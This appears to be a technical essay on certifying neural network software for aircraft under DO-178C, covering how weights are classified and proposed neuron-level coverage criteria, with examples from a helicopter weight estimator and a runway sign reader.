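AVSI, an aerospace research group whose members included Airbus, Boeing and the FAA, states in its *Final Report AFE 87* (2020) that engineers gain confidence that software performs only its intended functions by combining requirements-based tests with a design whose structure they can inspect and map to those requirements. Machine learning removes their ability to inspect and map the design in this way. Cofer (2023) adds in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that coverage of a network can't detect missing requirements or insufficient training data.

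### The objectives of Table A-7 one by one

Table A-7 of DO-178C contains the coverage objectives and two objectives about the tests themselves. The verdicts below apply to inference code with frozen weights.

| Objective | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. Test procedures are correct | Met |
| 2. Test results are correct and discrepancies explained | Met for the arithmetic; no clear meaning for a single poor estimate |
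| 3. Coverage of high-level requirements | Met, but statistical requirements need a sample size |
| 4. Coverage of low-level requirements | Met for the algorithm; no clear meaning for what the network learned |
| 5. MC/DC | Trivial |
| 6. Decision coverage | Trivial in looped or branchless code |
| 7. Statement coverage | Trivial |
| 8. Data and control coupling | Met between components; trivial between layers on one processor core |
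| 9. Compiled code with no counterpart in the source | Met, with the usual effort |

Ordinary review can address objective 1. For objective 2, testers can run the same inputs through the inference code and the original trained model and compare the outputs. Valot and colleagues require the outputs to be identical to the last bit. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that writes C code for trained networks and allows differences within the range of numerical error. If the outputs differ by more than the chosen criterion allows, engineers can look for the cause in the code, the compiler or the processor.

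An error in a helicopter's estimated weight is harder to classify. Valot and colleagues require the average error to stay below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight, and on the test data it was 1.9%. One very poor estimate does not by itself violate a requirement on the average, so it isn't clear what would need explaining.

The statistical form of the requirement also affects objective 3. Dmitriev and colleagues expect conventional analysis to show that the tests cover a network's high-level requirements, but testing a requirement about an average takes enough samples. Valot and colleagues calculated that they needed more than 1,811 samples to be 99% confident that the true average error lay within 5% of the measured one, and they had 2,110. The calculation depends on the test samples resembling the takeoffs the helicopter will make in service.

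Whether a project can meet objective 4 depends on what the low-level requirements are. If they describe the algorithm, testers can cover each operation. In the workflow that Dmitriev and colleagues propose, the trained model serves as the low-level requirements. They conclude that nobody could then demonstrate test coverage, because people cannot identify individual requirements in the model.

The small networks easily satisfied objectives 5 to 7. These objectives take effort only if the programmer has written separate branches for individual neurons.

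Objective 8 is useful where the network meets other software. For example, the component that scales the inputs must use the same limits that the developers used in training. The objective adds little between the network's layers, because a single run passes every layer's output to the next. If a developer counts the dependencies that the tests have exercised, as the FAA handbook proposed, one run gives a full score. The objective becomes more useful between layers when several processor cores share the work. The tool of Aït-Aïssa and colleagues generates code in which cores exchange results through shared memory, and the receiving core must wait for a signal before it reads. A core that reads too early would use old data even though every line of code had run.

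Objective 9 matters when, for example, a compiler rearranges a loop to process several numbers at once. Verifying the added instructions is laborious, as it is for any numerical software.

### What coverage still finds

Defenders of the existing objectives can fairly reply that this is a reason to add evidence about the weights while still measuring the code. A network with perfect weights can still be dangerous if the program around it has a defect. AVSI calls the current guidance "necessary but insufficient" for machine learning and expects any implementation of a network to meet the guidance's intent. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the aviation standard being drafted for machine learning leaves DO-178C unchanged for this part of the work. In the runway sign project, Dmitriev and colleagues found no significant difference between generating source code from a network and established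 software practice.

In the helicopter software, structural coverage would be useful for the code around the network. Before the network runs, a separate check rejects inputs from outside its operating conditions, using rules of the form "parameter 1 is below one limit and parameter 10 is above another". These are conventional decisions with several conditions, so at level A the MC/DC objective would no longer be trivial. Other code scales each input to between 0 and 1, and Valot and colleagues test it with values inside the permitted range, at its limits and beyond them. At power-up, the software also verifies a checksum to confirm that the weights are intact. The code that handles a failed checksum runs only if a tester deliberately damages the weights file, so coverage would show if that test had been forgotten.

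General-purpose neural network libraries are another likely source of gaps, because they contain code for many kinds of layer and a given network may use only three or four. Coverage analysis would reveal the unused code as extraneous or deactivated. A generator that writes code only for the layers in one network avoids most of these gaps.

There is little published evidence of coverage finding defects in inference code. The nearest example concerns conventional drone software. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) reports that the first measurement gave lower statement and decision coverage than expected for several files and showed the developers untested paths.

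Valot and colleagues found an implementation problem by comparing their network's outputs with those of the original trained model. They tried nine combinations of processor, compiler settings and number format, and one did not reproduce the model's outputs exactly. The compiler had merged multiplications and additions into single instructions, which round the result once instead of twice. The source code was correct, and a test would have covered the same source statements with or without the merged instructions. A compiler setting that enforces strict arithmetic removed the difference.

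## Treating the weights as parameter data or as requirements

Structural coverage shows little about a neural network's weights, but other DO-178C objectives might apply to them, depending on how the developer classifies them. For the helicopter weight estimator, Valot and colleagues classify the network's weights as a parameter data item (PDI), DO-178C's term for a data file that changes the software's behaviour without changing its code. Dmitriev and colleagues instead classify the whole trained model as low-level requirements. Both groups try to use the standard without changing it.

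### The rules for parameter data

DO-178C added parameter data items (PDIs) for configuration tables and databases that developers produce and modify separately from the program. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) notes that authorities previously handled such files through project-specific reviews.

*Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020), a paper by the RTCA and EUROCAE user group Forum for Aeronautical Software, describes a typical case. A level A engine controller reads a table of corrections for its pressure sensor, and a sensor error could make the engine flame out. The software requirements give the table's size and the permitted range of its values. The factory calibrates each sensor, loads the table and checks it in the acceptance test.

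This arrangement lets a developer verify the program once and each new file separately. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) stresses that the developer must meet all of the conditions for doing so:

- Tests have shown that the code correctly handles files that stay within the limits in the high-level requirements.
- The code is robust against files with an invalid structure or invalid attributes, such as values outside their range.
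- The developer can verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents.
- The project's records allow people to manage the file separately.

Two objectives in Table A-5 then apply to the file itself. Objective 8 (levels A to D) is that the file "is correct and complete". The file must have the structure that the high-level requirements define and contain nothing else, and each element must have "the correct value" and be consistent with the others. Objective 9 (levels A to C) is that verification has covered every element. In *Table A-5 Objectives #8, 9 Differences* (2022), the same forum describes objective 9 as equivalent, in some sense, to structural coverage of code, and suggests that a developer could meet it by linking each element to the tests that verify it.

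### The helicopter weight estimator

Operators currently estimate a helicopter's weight by adding up the weights of the empty helicopter, crew, fuel and payload, and the result is deliberately pessimistic. A better estimate would improve terrain warnings and calculations of how long mechanical parts will last. Valot and colleagues found no obvious formula relating the flight parameters to the weight, so they could not specify the right output for a given input. Their main performance requirement therefore limits the average error.

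Their model is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type of recurrent network whose units each store a number c from one time step to the next. At each step t, a unit calculates three "gates", f, i and o, and a candidate value g. Each of these is a weighted sum of the current inputs x and the previous outputs h, clamped to between 0 and 1. For the gate f, the calculation is:

fₜ = clamp(W·xₜ + R·hₜ₋₁ + B)

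The other two gates and the candidate have their own arrays W, R and B. The unit then updates its stored value and its output:

cₜ = fₜ·cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·gₜ

hₜ = oₜ·clamp(cₜ)

The gates control how much of the old value the unit keeps, how much of the candidate it adds and how much of the result it passes on. A final layer combines the outputs into a number between 0 and 1, which the software converts to kilograms on a scale from the helicopter's empty weight to its maximum takeoff weight.

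The team's original design used smooth functions for the gates and ReLUs elsewhere. Valot and colleagues replaced both with clamps because the smooth functions need slow exponential calculations and the ReLUs let values grow without limit. This changes what the network computes, so they allow for further training if its accuracy falls below the requirement.

After training, the team exports the network to ONNX, an open file format for neural networks. The exported model description contains the operations, their order and the weight values. The team divides it into an algorithm, which becomes source code, and the weights, which become a parameter data item (PDI). The team expects the weights to change more often than the algorithm, and this division lets it retrain the network without revising the documents for the code. But according to the forum's 2020 paper, changing the contents of a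 PDI file that was filled before certification still calls for an impact analysis, re-verification and re-certification.

The PDI requirements specify the dimensions of each array and a limit on its norm, a measure of the overall size of its values. The norm of each trained W and R array must be smaller than its norm before training. Valot and colleagues justify this limit on the grounds that training usually keeps weights near their starting values and that common training techniques tend to shrink them. They also use interval bound propagation, which calculates the possible range of every intermediate result from the ranges of the inputs, to show that the results fit the chosen number formats. This supports the condition that the code is robust to the contents of the file.

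To meet the condition on separate management, they keep the weights out of the source design and link them into the final program as constants. An authority might ask whether these constants still count as a separate file under DO-178C.

### The qualified code generator

The team built a formal model of the algorithm in Scade, a design tool for safety-critical software, and used its code generator to produce C code. DO-178C normally requires people to verify the output of such a tool. They can omit that work if the tool is qualified, meaning that somebody has produced evidence about the tool itself, with more evidence required for more critical software. Qualification of the Scade generator removes two activities from the helicopter project:

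| Activity | Needed with the qualified generator? |
|---|---|
| Low-level tests of the generated network and scaling code | No |
| Verification of data flow and control flow in the generated code | No |
| Low-level tests of libraries, hardware interfaces and data recording | Yes |
| Inspection of the Scade design against the model description | Yes |
| High-level tests of accuracy, numerical stability and execution time | Yes |
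| Checks on the weights file | Yes |

Qualifying the generator provides no evidence about the weights, because the Scade design refers to them only as imported constants. The team checks the weights file separately, using the checksum (a short number derived from the file's contents) and the limit on the norms.

### The correct value of a weight

An engineer can check a sensor's correction table by applying a known pressure and seeing whether the corrected reading is right. A single weight has no comparable reference value, so only the complete set of weights can be right or wrong. In the small network that calculates the distance between two numbers, the first neuron computes x₁ − x₂, and the output multiplies the result by v₁ = 1. If a developer doubles both weights inside the neuron and halves v₁, the output stays the same for every input. The weight on x₁ can therefore be 1 or 2, depending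 on v₁. The clamps in the helicopter network prevent this rescaling, but a developer could still reorder the units along with their weights without changing the output, apart from rounding.

*DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* points out that a value can be within the permitted range and still be incorrect under objective 8. The forum's 2020 paper gives the example of a flight control system whose settings file can contain an error that is within the valid ranges but still affects safety. The limit on the norms is especially loose, because a file of zeros would satisfy it even though the helicopter would then report its empty weight at every takeoff.

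The checksum is stricter, but it only confirms that each weight has the value that training produced. The file of zeros would also pass if training had produced it. A developer can write the trained values into a requirement and show that the file matches it, but nobody has derived those values from the helicopter's requirements.

The high-level tests compare the estimates with known weights and would easily reject the file of zeros. They provide evidence about the weights as a set, through an average over 2,110 samples, but this falls well short of verifying all the behaviour that results from the file. Dmitriev and colleagues reject the PDI classification because they consider such verification practical for small, simple sets of parameters but impossible for a large model that people cannot understand. Valot and colleagues quote the conditions on robustness and separate management, and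 their tests support both, but they offer no argument that they can verify all the resulting behaviour. Without that argument, DO-178C does not permit them to verify the weights separately from the code.

A developer could meet the letter of Objective 9 by linking all the weights to a single test, because any takeoff record makes the code read every weight. As with structural coverage of the code, this would show that the software had used each weight, but not that the test would have exposed a bad one.

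A developer might instead seek assurance from the tool that fills the file. According to the forum's 2020 paper, if nobody verifies a PDI file against objectives 8 and 9, the tool that fills it must be qualified under the criterion for tools that can introduce errors into airborne software. For a neural network, those tools would include the training program. Qualification could show that the program adjusts the weights as designed, but the final weights would still depend on the training data.

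### The trained model as low-level requirements

DO-178C, as quoted in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), defines low-level requirements as those from which a programmer can write source code "without further information". A trained model meets this definition because it specifies every multiplication and addition. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore propose to train the network as part of system development and hand the finished model to the software team as low-level requirements. The model may need a few written additions, such as a specification of the matrix operations.

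The proposal follows an established practice in DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C for model-based development. A control engineer may design a control law as a diagram, and a programmer or code generator produces code from it. The written requirements on which the diagram is based serve as the high-level requirements.

This restores the chain of documents that DO-178C expects. The high-level requirements describe what the sign reader must recognise and how accurately, the model is the detailed design, and each loop in the code traces to an operation in the model. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* adds that a requirement without linked code is often one that somebody forgot to implement. Checking for such requirements would reveal a layer of the network that a developer had left out.

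The connection between the high-level requirements and the model is the hardest to verify. An engineer who draws a control diagram can explain why each block is there, and a reviewer can compare that explanation with the requirements, but nobody can do this for the weights. Dmitriev and colleagues accept that human review cannot establish whether the model is accurate, consistent and traceable. They suggest that running the model on test data could help with some of these objectives, as simulation does under DO-331, if the developer also shows that the data are correct and complete. They conclude that this would not resolve traceability and coverage.

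If the weights are treated as low-level requirements, objective 4 of Table A-7, test coverage of low-level requirements, can't be met. A reviewer has to judge whether each requirement has adequate tests. If each multiplication counts as a requirement, one input exercises all of them, and the review reveals nothing. If each weight counts as a requirement, the reviewer can't tell which inputs would test it, because no document describes the effect that the weight should have. It would make more sense to test learned behaviours, such as reading a sign through fog, but the model contains no list of them. If the high-level requirements mention fog, tests can cover it, but those tests count towards objective 3 and don't show whether the model has also learned to rely on something that no requirement mentions, such as the colour of the grass behind the sign.

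Dmitriev and colleagues avoided this difficulty by restricting their proposal to level D, where the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply. They later used the same classification at level C for the runway sign reader.

At level D, objective 8 of Table A-5 requires each weight to have the correct value if the weights are parameter data, but no objective requires anyone to examine them if they are low-level requirements. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* explains that the committee dealt with parameter data in the high-level requirements so that the guidance would apply at level D. An authority could therefore reasonably object that calling the weights low-level requirements avoids a check intended for data of this kind. Dmitriev and colleagues could answer that the high-level tests still apply, and that DO-178C generally accepts such tests without an examination of the design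 for a function with only minor failure effects.

### Semantics preservation

Under both classifications, the software team receives a finished model and has to reproduce it on the aircraft's computer. Doing this faithfully is called semantics preservation. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre et al., 2025) defines it to mean that if the trained model meets its performance requirements, the deployed model must meet them too.

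Rounding is the main reason that the two models can differ. The 2025 paper distinguishes four levels of detail at which a developer can specify a model:

- Mathematical formulas, with exact numbers.
- Number formats, including what happens when a result is too large. An 8-bit integer, for example, cannot hold 127 + 1.
- The order of operations. With rounded numbers, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).
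- The processor's registers and instructions, which determine when rounding takes place.

If the two models agree at the last level, their outputs are identical to the last bit. Achieving this can be expensive, because the developer has to reproduce details of the training software that change from one version to the next. The alternative is to allow a bounded difference. Let f(x) be the true value for an input x, f₁(x) the trained model's output and f₂(x) the deployed model's output. For every input,

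|f(x) − f₂(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f₁(x)| + |f₁(x) − f₂(x)|

The deployed model's error is therefore no larger than the trained model's error plus the difference between their outputs. In an earlier version of the helicopter estimator, the trained model had an average error of 0.053 against a limit of 0.07. This left a margin of 0.017, so the deployed model would stay within the limit if its outputs never differed from the trained model's by more than that. The team calculated this margin for eight performance measures, and the smallest was 0.008.

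They then compared the outputs on 4,288 samples. On a processor designed for embedded systems, the largest difference was 0.0000007, more than 10,000 times smaller than the margin. A simulation with less precise 14-bit integers also stayed within the margin, with a largest difference of 0.002, but 12-bit integers gave a difference of 0.02 and failed.

These results were measured on a sample and are not proof for every possible input. The 2025 paper acknowledges this and leaves a proof of the margin to future work. The exact agreement in the newer helicopter project was also measured on test samples. That agreement is still fairly strong evidence about other inputs, because the same few operations process every input and the interval analysis separately addresses overflow.

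### What code generators guarantee

ACETONE is the code generator that Aït-Aïssa and colleagues extended to several processor cores. Its C code performs the operations in the description of a trained feedforward network, to within numerical error, and is structured so that engineers can estimate the longest time a calculation can take. The 2025 paper reports tests of ACETONE and another open-source generator, onnx2c, on a small network that estimates loads on an aircraft. The outputs of both generators' code differed from the trained model's by at most 0.0000007, against a margin of 0.015.

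Neither generator supports LSTM networks, so the helicopter team designed theirs by hand in Scade. Even for supported networks, the team always had to adjust the exported ONNX file before a generator would accept it. ONNX also leaves some operations incompletely defined. According to the 2025 paper, it is unclear whether a converted model is equivalent to the original without a qualified tool, sufficient service experience or a review of the model before and after conversion. Good agreement on test inputs is useful evidence, but unlike Scade's qualification, it does not allow a developer to omit verification activities.

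*Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE* (Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues, 2024) describes plans for similar support in AIDGE, an open-source platform for building and deploying neural networks. Each layer would keep the same label from the model to the source code, and anyone could repeat the process from the data onwards and get the same result. An auditor could then trace a line of code to a layer of the network, but not to a function such as recognising a sign in fog.

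### A faithful copy of a wrong model

With an exact match, a qualified generator and an intact weights file, a developer has good evidence that the aircraft runs the model that was trained. If it does, the accuracy measured on the training computer also applies to the aircraft. But the comparison of the two models does not use the true values, in this case the helicopters' actual weights. Valot, Fabre and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the software team can do its work without knowing them.

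It also means that none of these checks would detect an error in the trained model. Suppose the training records understate the payload on some types of flight. The network would learn to underestimate the weight on those flights, and the software would reproduce its estimates bit for bit. If the test records contained the same mistake, the accuracy tests would not reveal it either.

Accurate test records might not reveal rare, large errors. If the estimate were wrong by 10% of the maximum takeoff weight on one takeoff in a hundred, the average error of 1.9% would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points and stay well below the 3% limit. Someone would have to suspect those takeoffs and examine them separately, and neither the weights file nor the model description would identify them.

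## Coverage criteria defined on neurons

DO-178C measures coverage of code, and almost any test exercises most of a neural network's code. Since 2017, software engineering researchers have therefore tried to define coverage on neurons. A developer would run the tests, record every neuron's output and look for neurons, or combinations of neurons, that the tests had left unused. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) explains, by analogy with code, that high coverage suggests the tests have exercised more of the network's behaviour, so undetected bugs are less likely.

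### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed the first such measure. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test. For a set of neurons N and a set of tests T,

neuron coverage = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

where out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x, and the bars count the members of a set. The formula printed in their paper requires the output to exceed t on every test, but the text makes clear that one test is enough.

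With a threshold of zero, neuron coverage is close to statement coverage of unrolled inference code in which each neuron has its own branch. Unlike statement coverage, it does not depend on whether the programmer used branches, a loop or a max instruction. But it can miss the same faults, as in the earlier example, where the doubling network passes its two tests with full neuron coverage.

At higher thresholds, coverage depends heavily on t. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports coverage on eight networks, with the outputs in each layer scaled to between 0 and 1. The original test images covered an average of 85.6% of neurons at a threshold of 0, 22.8% at 0.2, 4.8% at 0.5 and 1.2% at 0.75. This dependence on the threshold probably explains why published figures seem to conflict. Pei and colleagues found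 that ten random inputs never covered more than 34% of a network's neurons at a threshold of 0.75. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all neurons.

A positive threshold also makes coverage depend on how the weights are scaled. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's answers unchanged, but the neuron's output doubles and may now exceed the threshold. MC/DC has a similar weakness, since its result depends on how a programmer structures the logic.

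### Value ranges and boundaries

Neuron coverage treats a neuron as either on or off. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed finer criteria based on the size of its output. They first run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest output of each neuron, lowₙ and highₙ. The tests must then reach particular parts of each neuron's range:

| Criterion | What full coverage requires for every neuron |
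|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage | An output in each of k equal sections between lowₙ and highₙ |
| Neuron boundary coverage | One output below lowₙ and one above highₙ |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | An output above highₙ |
| Top-k neuron coverage | A place among the k most active neurons of its layer on at least one test |

Each score is the share of these targets that the tests have reached. For the first criterion, it is the total number of sections reached divided by k × |N|.

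One test can reach only one section per neuron. With 1,000 sections per neuron, a single test scores at most 0.1%, and full coverage takes at least 1,000 tests. *DeepGini* (2019) points out that almost all single tests get the same score, so the criterion does little to help choose between them. The score also depends on k, the number of sections per neuron, which the developer chooses. Ma and colleagues ran 10,000 standard test images through LeNet-4, a small network that reads handwritten digits. The images covered 70.4% of the sections when k was 1,000, but 39.7% when k was 10,000.

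The same images reached only 9.1% of LeNet-4's boundary targets, and there is no reason to want 100%. A neuron's output should rarely leave its training range while the component stays within its operating conditions, because this happens only when an input differs from the training data. Some targets are also impossible to reach. If a ReLU neuron gave zero for any training image, no test can produce a lower output.

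Ma and colleagues also counted the different combinations of most active neurons across the layers. They ran 5,000 photographs through ResNet-50, a much larger image classifier, and obtained 4,999 combinations. Adding 5,000 altered photographs raised the count to as many as 9,998. For a network of this size, the measure gave little information beyond the number of images.

### MC/DC between layers

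Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, adapted MC/DC to neurons. Half of the six authors worked at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They treat each neuron as a decision whose conditions are the neurons in the layer before it. A neuron's sign is positive if its weighted sum is zero or more and negative otherwise. Two tests achieve sign-sign coverage of a pair of neurons, i in one layer and j in the next, if:

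- neuron i changes sign between the two tests;
- every other neuron in i's layer keeps its sign;
- neuron j changes sign.

The score is the share of such pairs that the tests cover. Three further criteria replace one or both sign changes with a change in value, and the developer decides how large that change must be.

Their worked example has two inputs and no biases. The first layer has three neurons, with sums a₁ = 4x₁ + x₂, a₂ = −2x₂ and a₃ = −x₁ + x₂. The first neuron in the next layer computes

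b = 2·relu(a₁) − 7·relu(a₂) + relu(a₃)

| Input | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 |
| Change of sign | yes | no | no | yes |

These two tests cover the pair of a₁ and b, but a₁ did not cause b to change sign. If only a₁ had switched off, b would have fallen from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as positive. It became negative because a₂ rose from 0 to 2, and it would have done so even if a₁ had stayed at 0.4. A condition in code has only two values, so holding its truth value fixed rules it out as the cause of a changed outcome, whereas a neuron can keep its sign while its size changes a great deal. Sign-sign coverage therefore does not demonstrate the independent effect that MC/DC is meant to show.

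Sun and colleagues trained ten digit classifiers and used an optimisation program to generate tests for them. Sign-sign coverage ranged from 86.7% to 100%. Between 5.8% and 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial examples, which are nearly identical inputs that the network labels differently. They considered this promising, but the program searched for the smallest change to an image that would satisfy each coverage target, and such a search tends to favour adversarial examples whatever the target is.

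### Why nobody can test every activation pattern

A more thorough criterion would require a test for every activation pattern, meaning every combination of neurons that are on and off. This resembles testing every path through a program. A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ patterns:

| ReLU neurons | Possible patterns |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 52 | about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 268 | about 5 × 10⁸⁰ |
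| 94,059 | a number with more than 28,000 digits |

The last three rows use the neuron counts that Pei and colleagues give for their smallest digit classifier, their largest digit classifier and ResNet-50. At a million tests a second, even a network with 52 neurons would take about 143 years to test.

The true number is usually lower because some patterns are impossible. In the small network that calculates the distance between two numbers, the two neurons can never both be on, which leaves three of the four patterns. Networks of practical size still have far too many patterns, and Sun and colleagues describe covering them all as computationally intractable. Even full coverage would not be conclusive, because one correct answer for each pattern does not determine the weights.

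### Surprise and layer-wise distributions

Other criteria measure many neurons together. Surprise adequacy measures how far a network's internal response to a test differs from its responses to the training data. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes two versions. One estimates how likely the test input is, given the training set, and the other calculates the distance between the neuron outputs for the test and those for the training data. Surprise coverage divides the range of these values into sections and counts how many sections the tests have reached.

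Yuan and colleagues proposed a layer-wise criterion, NLC, in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021). It uses covariance, which measures how strongly two neurons' outputs vary together across the tests. For a layer with m neurons,

NLC = (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

The score for the network is the sum over its layers. The criterion needs no threshold or choice of k, but Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that it is not really a coverage criterion. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, its variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set still contains the first two tests.

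Yuan and colleagues avoid this by updating the score only when it increases, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. The final score is 62.5 if the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 run first, and 100 if they run last. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found that the order reduced the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a developer cannot tell how much remains to be tested.

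### Experiments on finding errors

Most of the experiments measure whether tests with higher neuron coverage reveal more errors. Pei and colleagues provided the first evidence with a tool that alters an image until networks trained for the same task disagree about it. The tool can also try to activate an unused neuron as it alters the image. In three runs on 2,000 digit images, adding this coverage goal made the altered images differ more from the originals, but the tool found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements. Pei and colleagues consider this a good trade-off because many disagreements may have the same cause. That is reasonable, but they measured variety by adding up pixel differences, and images with very different pixels can still expose the same weakness.

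Ma and colleagues added adversarial images to standard test sets and found that coverage generally rose. On LeNet-4, for example, boundary coverage rose from 9.1% to 16.2% with one type of attack. But adding these images also doubled the test set from 10,000 to 20,000 digit images, and adding tests cannot lower coverage. The study did not compare this with adding 10,000 ordinary images, so it does not show how much of the increase came from errors.

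The following year, Li, Ma and colleagues questioned the earlier results in a short paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). In their preliminary experiments, adversarial examples were spread throughout the finely divided space that the criteria define, while natural examples were very sparse. They concluded that earlier studies had probably found errors because their methods searched for adversarial examples, and that high coverage contributed little.

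Harel-Canada and colleagues ran a much larger test. They modified two standard attack algorithms to encourage more even activity among a layer's neurons, which raises neuron coverage. They then generated 2,095 sets of 100 images for six classifiers and two networks that steer a car. They calculated 64 correlations between coverage and each of three desirable properties:

| Property of the tests | Correlations that strongly supported coverage | Negative correlations |
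|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | 2 of 64 | 33 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 |
| Balanced range of predictions | 3 of 64 | 21 |

As Harel-Canada and colleagues gave more weight to coverage, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35%. Part of this fall may have occurred because an algorithm that pursues two goals usually does less well on each. The study is therefore better evidence against using neuron coverage as a target than against measuring it after testing, which is the order that DO-178C requires. Harel-Canada and colleagues likewise warn against making neuron coverage the objective when generating tests, but do not call the measure useless.

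In 2020, Yan and others compared coverage-driven test generation with attacks that follow the network's gradients, which show how its output changes with its input. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicated the study and confirmed their finding that the coverage-driven method was less effective both at uncovering defects and at making networks more robust. It also found that retraining a network on gradient-based attacks did not repair the defects that coverage-driven tests had found, so the two methods do not find all the same problems.

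The most recent large study, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), applied seven criteria to five transformer language models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise. Ren and colleagues conclude that inputs added coverage mostly because they were new to the test set, whether or not the model got them wrong. The criteria did better as measures of variety, behaving as expected in 26 of 33 configurations for the spread of the inputs and in 30 of 33 for the balance of categories.

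These studies rely heavily on adversarial examples as a stand-in for faults, but an airport sign reader is more likely to encounter a faded sign or low sun than a deliberately altered image. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, warn that coverage may also be ineffective at finding faults with natural inputs. Kim and colleagues argue, however, that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different properties. In ordinary software, a single test that exposes a bug usually has much lower coverage than a set of tests that all pass. A weak correlation between coverage and errors therefore does not settle whether a coverage gap can reveal behaviour that nobody requested.

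One of Pei and colleagues' experiments comes closer to that question. They trained one digit classifier on data in which 30% of the nines had been relabelled as ones, and another on correct labels. Their tool generated images that the first network classified as one and the second as nine. By looking for training images similar to these, they identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images. This is a good example of finding unintended behaviour, but it relied on comparing the network with a correctly trained one, not on a gap in neuron coverage.

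### The premises of structural coverage applied to neurons

The reasoning from structural coverage to the absence of unintended behaviour rests on four premises.

The first is that testers derive the tests from the requirements. This can hold for a neural network if testers write the tests first and measure coverage afterwards, but not if a tool uses the network's weights to create inputs that activate particular neurons. DO-178C rejects coverage from tests written by looking at the code, and the same objection applies to inputs created this way.

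The second premise is that the design decisions behind a program's behaviour appear in its structure. In a neural network, a developer decides how many neurons a layer has, but training determines what each neuron does. Pei and colleagues defend neuron coverage by arguing that neurons tend to extract separate features of the input. They offer some evidence from a digit classifier with 268 neurons, of which each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, and images of different digits shared 46, so neuron activity is related to what the image shows. But more than half of the neurons active for one digit were also active for another, and Pei and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron cannot always be matched to a particular object or property.

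The third premise, that each piece of structure traces to a requirement, fails completely. A requirement to read a holding-position sign applies to the network as a whole. No document specifies what neuron 57 should respond to, so a reviewer cannot judge whether it responds correctly or is needed.

Without those two premises, the fourth is of little use to an engineer. When tests miss a branch in ordinary code, the engineer can read its condition and work out why. For an inactive neuron, the engineer has only a list of weights. A tool may be able to produce an image that activates the neuron, but that image may look like nothing a camera would record. The engineer still does not know whether the original tests left out fog, an unusual sign, or nothing important.

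Tests can achieve full neuron coverage and still miss a fault. Suppose a network that reads signs has learned to rely on the colour of the grass behind them. Pictures of signs on grass would activate the neurons involved, so those neurons would count as covered. The tests would reveal the problem only if they included a sign against snow or concrete.

### Uses that do not depend on the analogy

Defenders of these criteria can point to several uses that do not require neurons to correspond to design decisions. The best established is generating more tests. *DeepHunter* (2018) describes a tool that repeatedly alters inputs and uses coverage to guide the search. The tool raised coverage well above that of the starting images for every criterion tried. Higher coverage is not itself evidence of more errors, and Ren and colleagues found that coverage guidance increased the number of adversarial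 examples by less than 5%. But if the input could occur in service, an error found this way is real regardless of the criterion's merits. The 2022 replication gives a further reason to use such tools alongside gradient-based attacks.

Another use is finding neurons that never activate, which are somewhat like dead code. If a ReLU neuron gives zero for every possible input, a developer can remove it without changing the network's output. Tests can only identify candidates, because an untried input might still activate the neuron. Interval bound propagation, which the helicopter team used to calculate the possible range of intermediate results, can sometimes prove that a neuron's sum is never positive for inputs within their permitted ranges. Removing such a neuron makes the network smaller but does not remove any unintended behaviour.

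The criteria may be most useful for recognising unfamiliar inputs. Boundary coverage and surprise adequacy both compare a network's response to an input with its responses to the training data. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a newer criterion based on the idea that neuron states rarely seen with familiar inputs are more likely to accompany errors on unfamiliar ones. A developer could use such a measure to choose which of a million unlabelled road images people should examine first. Ren and colleagues' result is consistent with this use, since the criteria responded much more to new inputs than to errors.

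### Certification credit

No aviation authority appears to have granted certification credit for a neuron-based criterion, or to have published guidance that accepts one in place of structural coverage. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) predicts that such criteria are more likely than others to enter certification procedures because they resemble established software measures. However, the resemblance is mostly in how the measures are calculated.

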